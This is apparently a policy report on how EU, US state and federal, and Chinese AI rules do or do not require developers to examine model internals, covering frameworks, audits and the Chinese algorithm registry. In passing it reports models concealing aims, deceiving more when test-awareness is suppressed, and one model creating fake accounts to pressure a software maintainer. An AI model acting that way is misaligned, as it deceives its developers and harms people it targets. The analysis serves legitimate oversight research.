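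The EU's voluntary code of practice comes close to this approach. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits companies that sign to evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. Its examples include benchmarks, red teaming and models built with deliberate flaws, but no interpretability technique. Evaluators must minimise the risk that a model deceives them and have adequate access to the model, including its internal activity "as appropriate". Before release, the company files a report with the EU's AI Office that justifies its judgement that the risks are acceptable and says when that justification would no longer hold. A company could use probes to support this judgement or argue that it did not need them. Since August 2026 the AI Act has let the AI Office demand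 documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. The office sent its first formal requests for information that month, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

This freedom makes it hard for regulators to compare what companies submit. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies' biological risk evaluations differ in their methods, baselines and reporting formats. Small choices in method can greatly affect results. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had one language model sort British parliamentary questions by topic under eight reasonable set-ups. Accuracy barely changed, but the share of answers that fell below the same confidence threshold, and so needed human review, ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See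 the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, proposes a public classification of such choices, including what a company counts as a conclusive evaluation and when it stops testing. Companies would have to disclose their choices, but theal proposal would not restrict them.

"Use it or explain why not" gives the regulator a common point of comparison:

> A developer shall apply the methods on the agency's current list, or show with evidence that its alternative gives at least equal assurance.

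In its HACCP food safety guidance, the FDA described controls it would probably accept, and a company could use others if it showed scientifically that they were as safe. Samwald and colleagues take the same approach to cybersecurity, requiring a company that departs from certain listed measures to achieve the same objective another way and justify the alternative. For interpretability, a developer would file either the listed result or a comparison of its own method with the listed one. An official could check the comparison by running both methods on the same planted flaws.

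A "use it or explain" rule would fail if the agency accepted excuses, such as a bare statement that the listed probe did not suit the company's model. It could also fail if companies treated the listed method as mandatory, since Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies may come to see optional guidance as binding. Still, this kind of rule is probably the best way to introduce a method that works well on most models but not all. It is less useful while the agency has no methods to list.

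### Starting with disclosure

A disclosure clause can apply before any method has proved itself:

> With each system card, a developer shall state whether it examined the model's internals before release. If it did, it shall report the snapshot it examined, the methods, the number and source of the texts, the known error rates, any results it left out, and any decision the findings changed.

A company that had done nothing could answer in a single sentence. An official would check the answer against the company's records, which is easier than judging whether the work was good. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that disclosure rules can demand information that nobody can collect, and that agencies need expertise to verify what they receive. The clause avoids the first problem because it requires a company to report only what it did and what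 it knows.

Whether disclosure would change what companies do is less certain. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals is a useful comparison, although it requires more than disclosure. Companies must analyse how they could use fewer of these chemicals and have a state-authorised planner certify the plan, but they need not carry it out. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. The state reported that companies' use of toxic chemicals fell by 41% between 1990 and 1999, and credited the law with at least part of the fall. But toxic emissions also fell faster than the national average in many other New England states, some of which had no comparable programme.

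The law relied on companies finding changes that made economic sense for them. Interpretability offers some changes like this. A developer may want to find a fault before its customers do, or to copy a cheap monitor that a competitor has described. But disclosure is much less likely to make a company look for a reason to postpone a profitable release.

A disclosure rule could also produce boilerplate. If the law required only a description of how a company uses interpretability, the company could write every year that it "applies a range of techniques to inform its safety assessment". Specific questions make this harder, which is why the sample clause requires numbers and the results that the developer left out. For example, when Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the main set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although its answers had not changed. A reader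 who saw only the second figure would think the system much better than it was.

Disclosure makes most sense as a first stage. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the chief task of frontier regulation, at least for now, may be to help the public and policymakers understand the risks. Reports from every developer would reveal which methods several companies found useful and which they had dropped, and an agency could then choose candidates to test. The law could set out the next stage in advance:

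> Within twelve months after an independent body certifies that a method has passed the agency's published test on models from at least three developers, every developer must use that method or show that an alternative gives at least as much assurance.

The published test could combine the error limits in the performance-based clause with a trial on natural flaws that incidents had revealed. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that anyone can yet write a legal trigger based on a model's dangerous properties, because researchers still dispute how to identify and measure them. The trigger described here depends on how well a detector performs, which is easier to measure, though the doubt about planted flaws remains.

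Developers would have little reason to help a method pass if success brought them new duties. The independent body would therefore need its own staff, white-box access, and the power to test any method that companies disclosed. The law should also require the agency to explain publicly if no method has passed by a set date, since otherwise the first stage could last indefinitely. A method's certificate should lapse with each new generation of models, and the method should have to pass again, because a detector that worked on last year's models may miss the same flaw in this year's.

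## Do US frontier AI laws already reach interpretability practices?

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, and none requires developers to examine the inside of a model or disclose whether they have. None of the laws contains the word "interpretability" or an equivalent such as "explainability". But each requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and each bans false statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer's framework promises to use interpretability, a state can fine the developer for breaking that promise, but developers can leave interpretability out of their frameworks.

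### What the three laws require

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, then replaced the text with *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to the bill tracker BillSponsor. Illinois enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois went significantly further than the other two states by requiring annual independent audits.

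The laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer has trained such a model, or begun to, and earned more than $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

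Interpretability evidence is most relevant to the risk of a model evading control, because a model with a hidden aim might behave well until it had a chance to act. Many other findings about a model's internals would fall outside these laws. For example, a probe might show that a model flatters its users, but flattery is not a catastrophic risk under any of the definitions.

A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations, the use of outside evaluators and risks from the company's own use of its models. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report must summarise assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. The developer also sends a state agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk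 from internal use, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers must publish only basic facts about a model, such as its release date and intended uses, though they too must report serious incidents.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | Most in January 2027, framework and audit in January 2028 |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each topic | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
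| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

These penalties are small for the companies that face them. A developer with revenue of $500 million a year earns $1 million in about 18 hours. The penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that made a false statement would break the law without risking this fine.

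### The wording that comes closest

The most relevant topic in the framework is risk from internal use, which all three laws define to include "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, connects this provision with growing concern that advanced systems could evade their controls. A developer might assess this risk by suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested and checking whether its behaviour worsens. It might reduce the risk by running a probe on the model's internal activity while staff use it. A company that relied on either practice would include it in its framework. But a company could also address the risk without examining the model's internals, by monitoring its outputs and restricting what it can access.

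The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If most developers adopted a test for concealment, the others might have to explain how they approached it, but they could answer that they had considered the test and decided against it. None of the laws appoints anyone to decide when a consensus exists, and a company that dislikes a test can prevent a consensus by not adopting it.

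All three laws also define a model's weights as the numbers that help determine how it turns inputs into outputs, which is close to the subject matter of interpretability. But the operative provisions mention weights only in connection with theft, tampering and other unauthorised access. A developer must describe how it keeps unreleased weights secure, but not what it has learned from studying them.

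Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) gives SB 53 its lowest score, 0, for explainability. It notes that the law does not require mechanistic interpretability or audits of models' written reasoning. That is correct, but the law might still cover these methods when a company uses them voluntarily. The analysis also concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions", which is too harsh because large developers must also disclose the results of their assessments and do what their frameworks describe.

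### If a developer uses no interpretability

A large developer that has never trained a probe or looked for a circuit could probably comply with all three laws without mentioning interpretability in its framework or transparency report. The framework could describe behavioural tests for dangerous capabilities, monitoring of outputs and limits on what models can do inside the company, and the report could summarise the test results.

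Readers could not tell what that silence meant, as under Anthropic's June 2026 framework. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" doesn't solve this problem, because it covers what the company does about each topic but not the methods it has decided against using.

The Illinois audit would not reveal much either. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks, transparency reports and related duties, assesses the company's internal controls, and describes any material departure from the rules. The auditor does not have to judge whether the safety framework is adequate, so a developer that fully follows a weak framework could receive a clean report.

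The developer could still face legal action for claiming too much. All three laws prohibit a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. If the company announced that it had ruled out hidden aims in its model, a state attorney general could point out that it had run only behavioural tests, which a model might recognise as tests. The laws exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so a company could more easily defend saying that it had found no sign of a hidden aim than saying that none existed.

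### If a developer promises to use it

A different developer might include this commitment in its framework:

> Before release, we will run probes for deception on the final version of the model. We will not release the model until our safety team has finished investigating every score above its threshold.

Nobody required the company to make this commitment, but SB 53 obliges a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and lets the attorney general seek a penalty if the developer does not follow it. New York and Illinois do the same. Once the commitment is in the framework, the developer would break the law if it skipped the probes, ran them only on an early snapshot, or released the model before the investigation was over.

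If the company had instead written that it "may use interpretability techniques where appropriate", it could skip them every time and still comply. Anthropic's September 2026 white-box analysis would have breached the sample commitment above because it used an early snapshot, but it would not have breached a vaguer one. A company's lawyers would have good reason to prefer vaguer wording, so making frameworks enforceable may also make them less informative.

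Enforcement depends on someone discovering the breach. In California and New York, an attorney general would have to learn about the missing probes from an employee, an incident or a contradiction between published documents. In Illinois, from 2028, the auditor could ask for the probe scores and the safety team's records. The law grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can limit note-taking.

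Those materials would usually show whether the developer had run the probes, but not whether the probes worked. To check that, the auditor might need to test them on altered copies of the model, and the law does not expressly provide for outside testing or access to weights. The auditor could argue that it needed such access, but the developer could answer that records are enough to check compliance. The auditor must have experience employing people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but those experts need not know anything about interpretability.

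Even if a fine were certain, it might not deter a company from breaking its promise. If investigating a high probe score would cause a delay costing $40 million, a company that thought only about money would rather pay a $1 million penalty. The threat of publicity probably matters more. Customers, recruits and other regulators would learn that the company had released a model without completing a safety check it had promised.

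Developers can also change their frameworks. California, New York and Illinois require a company to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change. A company that dropped its commitment to use probes would have to explain why, but would not need anyone's permission. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) acknowledges that the law holds developers accountable for their own commitments, but argues that transparency alone is insufficient. For interpretability, the main limitation is that each company chooses its own commitments.

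### What companies have put in their frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a document to comply with the law, separate from their better-known safety policies. Anthropic calls its Frontier Compliance Framework its compliance document for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It also describes how Anthropic evaluates models in tiers, protects their weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic's announcement of the framework does not mention interpretability, although evidence from a model's internals would be most useful for sabotage and loss of control.

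Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The company says the policy reflects what it believes best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law. OpenAI has made a similar division. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under California's law and also covers loss of control. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, it said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

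An interpretability commitment, such as a promise to examine a model's internals before release, would therefore be legally enforceable in Anthropic's compliance framework but might not be in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic can also change or remove commitments in that policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges the company to reverse changes that weakened its commitments to pause. The institute also wants OpenAI to make the thresholds in its safety framework measurable and externally enforceable.

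An attorney general could challenge the division. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit that description. The state could argue that a company cannot choose which of its safety policies counts. The company would reply that the law requires it to publish and follow one framework, which it has clearly identified, and that punishing it for ambitious voluntary policies would discourage it from writing any. The company's reading seems more natural, since the law repeatedly refers to "its" framework in the singular.

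The ban on false statements applies regardless of the answer to that question. It covers what a frontier developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, even outside the documents the law requires. If a company said in a system card, voluntary policy or blog post that it had examined a model's internals for signs of sabotage when it had not, it would probably have broken the law. A promise is harder to challenge, because a company can sincerely intend to keep it and later change its mind.

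Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the law gives companies flexibility in how they implement safety measures. Anthropic also argues that the law prevents companies from quietly abandoning practices they adopted voluntarily. That is true of any practice a company includes in its compliance framework, but the law offers much less protection for interpretability work that a company describes only outside that framework.

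### If a developer finds something alarming and keeps quiet

Suppose that two weeks before a release, a developer's researchers suppress a model's recognition of tests and see its rate of deception rise sharply. The developer then releases the model without telling anyone about the result. Something similar happened with Claude Opus 4.7, but Anthropic published the result.

The result would almost certainly not count as a critical safety incident, which a developer must report within days. Under all three laws, unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. The remaining category, which also appears in Anthropic's June 2026 framework, covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" outside an evaluation designed to elicit them. The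 researchers saw deception only in an experiment designed to elicit it.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments to SB 53 limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. This makes the reporting duty easier to apply, since an injury is easier to establish than a warning sign. It also excludes most of what interpretability could contribute, because the main reason to look inside a model is to find dangers before they cause harm.

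The definition in the state laws might exclude even some dangerous behaviour outside a laboratory. It probably would not have covered an incident in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. The model was deceiving the maintainer rather than Anthropic, and the UK AI Security Institute reported no harm.

The transparency report is a more promising route. It must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk "and the results", so if the framework included the suppression experiment among those assessments, the developer could not lawfully leave it out. If the framework did not name the experiment, a developer that wanted to keep the results private could more easily argue that the work was research and not part of any assessment under the framework.

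If the report stated that the model's good behaviour in tests showed how it would behave in use, omitting the experiment would make that statement misleading. The company might reply that the experiment may also have suppressed the model's general caution, and this ambiguity could help the company show that it had acted reasonably. Leaving out an inconvenient result is easier to defend when the methods are less mature.

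The laws also do not expressly require a developer to update its transparency report, which is due at or before release, when researchers learn something new about an unchanged model. If the company uses the model internally and assesses the resulting catastrophic risk, it might report the finding to the state in its next confidential summary. The public might not learn of the finding until the company releases a substantially modified version.

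California and Illinois protect some employees who report safety concerns. The employee must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A safety tester would usually qualify, but a researcher who found evidence of such a danger by chance while studying a model's circuits might not, because the protection depends on the employee's responsibilities. The final version of New York's law contains no whistleblower protections, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports.

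### Where a state could ask for more

New York could probably require interpretability disclosures without passing another law. The RAISE Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules to implement the act. The office may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would facilitate safety and transparency. It could use that power to ask large developers whether and how they examined a model's internals before release.

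Permission to "consider" a requirement probably includes permission to impose one, though a developer might argue otherwise. The phrase appears in a section headed "Rulemaking authority", alongside examples such as extra information after an incident. The power is more clearly limited to reporting and publication. A rule requiring a developer to run a particular probe, or to reach a particular score, would go well beyond it.

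California officials have less room to act. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services set up reporting channels and recognise equivalent federal rules on incidents, but gives it no general power to decide what a framework must contain. From 2027, the Department of Technology will recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers. The attorney general could try to insist on more detail by arguing that a vague framework was not a "compliant document". Otherwise the legislature would have to amend the law.

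*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policies. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies verify the companies' claims. The authors count the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that will shape how California manages risk for years, and they think the state needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. One of them now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

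For interpretability, that approach works only if the disclosures include the relevant evidence. If companies leave interpretability out of their compliance frameworks and classify the results as research, the state will learn little about it, even if it verifies everything else well.

SB 53 turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty. According to the law's findings, the major developers were already publishing frameworks as an industry best practice, and SB 53 then made frameworks compulsory for large developers. The think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, calls this process a "complex coevolution between governments and companies". Interpretability could follow the same path, but legislators would first need a practice that several companies shared.

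### Federal bills

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July, borrows much of the state laws' structure. Its main duties would apply to developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. These developers would have to publish a framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor each year. Those provisions do not mention interpretability. The list of framework topics also omits the state laws' phrase about models that circumvent oversight, though the Commerce Department could add that subject when it sets minimum requirements.

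The bill is more promising in its treatment of very large developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period. Each would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards were adequate, which is much harder than judging whether the developer had followed its own framework. To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan describing the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposed to use, and the Commerce Department could grant the licence only if it found every element adequate.

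An applicant could therefore propose to use probes or experiments that suppress a model's recognition of tests. The department could refuse an applicant that relied only on behavioural tests and had no way to check for concealment. It would have to revoke a licence if new technology made the organisation's methods obsolete. These powers would let the department raise the standard of evidence as interpretability improved, without Congress naming a technique.

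The verifier's access would also be broader than an Illinois auditor's. A very large developer would have to provide "materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information reasonably necessary for the assessment, and the verifier would have to report any material limit on its access. The word "systems" does not guarantee access to a model's internal activity, but a verifier whose licensed plan depended on probes could argue strongly that it needed such access.

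Under the bill, safeguards are adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. If a model's expected benefits are worth $20 billion and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, its safeguards are adequate if the chance of catastrophe is below 2%. A finding that raised the verifier's estimate from 1% to 3% would change the verdict. In practice nobody can estimate the probability that precisely, and most interpretability findings would not justify a particular number. Still, a verifier would have a reason to look for interpretability findings that bear on the risk, which an auditor who only checks compliance lacks.

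The incentives for verifiers are mixed. An organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But it would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The possibility of losing its licence might persuade a verifier to examine a model's internals, but the immunity would reduce its legal risk if it didn't.

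Developers would face larger penalties under the bill than under the state laws. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that ignored a commitment in its framework for 60 days could owe $60 million, more than the cost of a $40 million delay. The bill would also require developers to report any loss of control, even if no one was injured, so an incident like the attack on the software maintainer might qualify.

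The bill is weaker than California's law in one respect. Its ban on false statements covers only those a developer knowingly makes in a transparency report about subjects the report must address. A false claim about interpretability in a blog post could break California's law but would fall outside the bill's ban.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closer to providing white-box access. It would require developers of advanced systems to join a Department of Energy testing programme and supply materials on request, which could include model weights. Government researchers with the weights could train their own probes instead of relying on the developer's account. Like Anthropic's leaked draft, both bills need Congress to act before they can affect any company. They will lapse unless Congress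 passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, two days after New York's law takes effect.

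## What does China's filing system make companies say about how their algorithms work?

China already requires companies to explain how their algorithms work, which no US state does. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can shape public opinion have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which publishes a short description of each algorithm's "operating mechanism". This is the clearest case of a government collecting such explanations at scale. The published descriptions are so general that they reveal almost nothing about how a model works internally, and when the CAC wanted closer control of chatbots, it started testing the chatbots' answers.

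### What the rules require

The first rules, the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by DigiChina, 2022), cover algorithms that recommend, rank, filter or generate content. Article 16 requires a provider to tell users about the algorithm and to publicise its basic principles, purposes and "main operational mechanisms" in a suitable manner. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of China's AI rules by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, describes the duty to users as explaining the basic logic of the recommendations. That is close to the "general logic" that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document, and the company decides how much detail to give.

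Article 8 is more demanding, requiring providers to "regularly examine, verify, assess, and check algorithmic mechanisms, models, data, and application outcomes". On its face this goes further than the laws of California, New York or Illinois, because companies must check mechanisms as well as outcomes. But the provisions do not define a mechanism or explain how to verify one. The same article bans algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and an official could check for that by looking at what the designers set the algorithm to maximise, without studying a trained network.

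Article 12 of the provisions also encourages providers to improve the transparency and explainability (可解释性) of their rules for searching, ranking and displaying content, but does not require it. DigiChina translates the Chinese term as "understandability". Chinese researchers also use it for interpretability, but here it refers to the rules for showing content.

A second set of rules took effect in January 2023 and covers "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated or AI-edited text, voices, images and video. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), available in English from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, require both the companies that offer these services and those that supply the technology to file, and to periodically review and verify their algorithms' mechanisms.

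The third set, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), applies the same filing duty to generative AI that can shape public opinion. It also requires providers under inspection to explain the "algorithm mechanisms, etc. for training data", in AGORA's translation. The law firm CMS translates the phrase similarly. If the phrase covers only training data, a company might satisfy it by describing how it collected and labelled the data. The more natural reading is that the company must explain the algorithm too, since a data set has no algorithm mechanism.

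The interim measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally without having to explain it to inspectors under these measures. The US state laws are broader in this respect because they require large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use.

### One filing, step by step

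Early filings included the algorithm behind the "hot search" list on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The list shows the topics attracting the most attention. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) worked out what a filing involves from the published entries and a user manual on the registry's website.

A company first has to decide whether its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". If so, it must file within 10 working days of launch. It submits its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish.

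Screenshots in the manual show that the company must also name every open-source and self-built data set it used for training and give the source of each. It must state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and upload an "Algorithm Security Self-Assessment" as a PDF. Other pages of the form have titles such as "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism", but the manual does not show what companies must enter there.

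National or provincial officials then have 30 working days to respond. They must accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry if the materials are complete. Under the provisions, acceptance does not depend on whether the explanation is informative. A company that files false materials can lose its filing and, in serious cases, be fined up to 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000. Once its filing is accepted, a company must display the number in its app or on its website, with a link to the published entry.

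The CAC usually publishes a single page with six short answers, under headings that include "Algorithm Fundamentals" and "Algorithm Operating Mechanism". It does not publish the list of data sets or the self-assessment. Sheehan and Du found that the registry did not appear to give the government direct access to companies' algorithms or code, although some observers had assumed it did.

In November 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) moved these filings to a new website. The site handles generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain together, according to the CAC's *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). IT之家's *网信办：互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线，可一体化开展生成式人工智能、算法等备案* (2026) reports that the public can search it by company, filing name or filing number. The CAC's notice mentions no change in what companies have to submit.

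### What a published entry reveals

Weibo's entry describes its hot search algorithm as adding together three kinds of popularity and multiplying the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". In symbols, a topic's score is

H = (S + D + P) × r

where S is its popularity in searches, D in discussion and P in dissemination, and r is the coefficient. Sheehan and Du remark that someone who knew nothing about this algorithm could essentially have guessed the description.

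Suppose one topic scores 60 for searches, 20 for discussion and 20 for dissemination, with a coefficient of 1, while another scores 30 for each with a coefficient of 1.2. The first gets 100 and the second gets 108, so the second ranks higher only because of its coefficient. Weibo does not explain in this description how it calculates the coefficient, how it counts a search, over what period, or when its staff step in, although Article 11 of the 2022 provisions requires providers to have a way to intervene manually in key places such as hot search terms.

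Even so, Weibo could describe a formula that people had written, whereas a language model's developers write no such formula for its answers. A company filing a chatbot entry at the same level of detail might explain that the model splits the user's text into fragments, predicts the next fragment with a neural network trained on large amounts of text, and filters the result. That description would fit almost any chatbot, including one that had acquired a hidden aim in training.

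The registry's question about data sets is much better because a company has to give names and sources, so it cannot give a generic answer. An official could compare the list with other records or ask why a data set was missing. The list would not explain what a model had learned from the data, but it shows that a mandatory form can get specific facts from companies when its questions are specific.

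### A separate registration for chatbots

Officially, generative AI services go through the same filing as recommendation algorithms. In practice, the CAC has added a second, much tougher procedure for them, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. The lawyers described the original algorithm filing as largely a formality.

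| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI registration |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Recommendation, deep synthesis and generative AI services that can shape public opinion | Generally, generative AI offered to the public |
| Timing | Within 10 working days after launch | Before launch |
| What the company submits | Facts about the service, data sets, a self-assessment and text for publication | Documents that include a self-assessment, a service agreement, data-labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions |
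| What officials do | Check that the materials are complete | Test the model, sometimes over several rounds |

For the second procedure, the company creates test accounts so that provincial officials can try the model. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced the testing to other agencies. If the officials dislike the model's behaviour, the company fine-tunes it and the officials test it again, until the CAC is satisfied. A company cannot formally fail, but it may repeat this process for a long time.

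Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who said many companies only had to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, co-author of the Carnegie study, concluded that regulators treated registration more like a licence, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. Bit Wise's interviews mostly support Sheehan for chatbots offered to the public, but the lawyers' accounts sometimes conflicted, and the procedures kept changing.

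The CAC has not published what it tests. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content would come first, which in China includes political content. The interim measures require generated content to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibit, among other things, material that incites subversion or separatism. An official can check this by asking the model questions and reading its answers, without knowing anything about its internal activity.

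None of the five documents that Bit Wise lists is specifically about a model's internals, though a company could include findings about them in its self-assessment. China has since finalised a national standard for generative AI services, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The additions that CSET highlights are about training data, such as procedures for keeping out personal information and copyrighted work. CSET doubts that the standard's stricter parts can be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

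### How many companies have filed

People often confuse the two procedures when they count filings. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* reports 3,739 generative AI tools from about 2,353 companies by April 2025, with 250 to 300 more each month. But only about 300 services had completed the tougher registration by the end of 2024, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Most of the 3,739 must therefore have completed only the algorithm filing. One batch of deep synthesis filings in August 2024 added 487 algorithms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*.

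The tougher registration has grown quickly too. MLex reports 748 registered services at the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026 there were 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps and functions that only call a registered model had gone through a separate procedure with local offices. New registrations rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in 2026. The rise may be due to an easier process, since the head of the CAC promised in August 2024 to streamline it and cut companies' costs, but more companies may also have applied.

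The Cyberspace Administration of China also reports that only one service changed its filed information in September and October 2026, although more than 1,100 were already on the list. AI companies update their models far more often than this suggests. They may have filed new versions as new services or failed to report changes, or the filed information may be too general for a new version to alter it. Interpretability evidence would need updating much more often than these filings.

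### Enforcement and expertise

The best-documented enforcement is over missing paperwork. In July 2023 a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) quotes the store's explanation that the apps lacked the licences they needed to operate in China. The deep synthesis rules require app stores to check for filings and security assessments, and Mondaq's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint* reports that the major stores now do this before they list a generative AI app. The 2022 provisions allow companies to file after launch, but companies that want to launch a generative AI app in those stores must in effect file first.

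This gives a company a strong reason to file, but much less reason to explain its algorithm well. Neither Sheehan and Du nor Bit Wise describes the CAC punishing a company for explaining its algorithm vaguely. The CAC publishes only successful registrations, so outsiders cannot tell how often officials sent a filing back for more detail.

The officials may also have struggled to use what they received. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, "had to rely on a mix of metaphors and simplified language" to explain themselves to the CAC. This is a single anecdote from the registry's early days, and the agency may have hired more specialists since. But even experts would have trouble with the volume. If a specialist spent a week on each new generative AI algorithm, the CAC would have needed more than 60 specialists to keep up with the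 250 to 300 that arrived every month. One of the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed said the agency was struggling to keep up with registrations and was considering reserving the thorough procedure for high-risk models. A US regulator would not have this problem because it would oversee only a handful of frontier developers.

### Insight or standard paragraphs?

The registry has given the Chinese government, and everyone else, a good inventory of algorithms. For *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, the consultancy Trivium China collected the records in a spreadsheet and used them to study how many generative AI tools China has, where companies build them, which sectors they serve and what role the state plays. A government needs this kind of information to know whom to regulate, but the records do not show how any of the models work.

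Sheehan and Du make the best case that the registry can help regulators learn about algorithms. Before it existed, they write, Chinese officials "didn't know what they didn't know". Even a basic description of an algorithm could show the CAC what information it lacked, and the CAC could then demand more. They compare this with China's early attempts to control the internet, which looked clumsy and which many people called futile. Over time, the government learned enough to tighten those controls.

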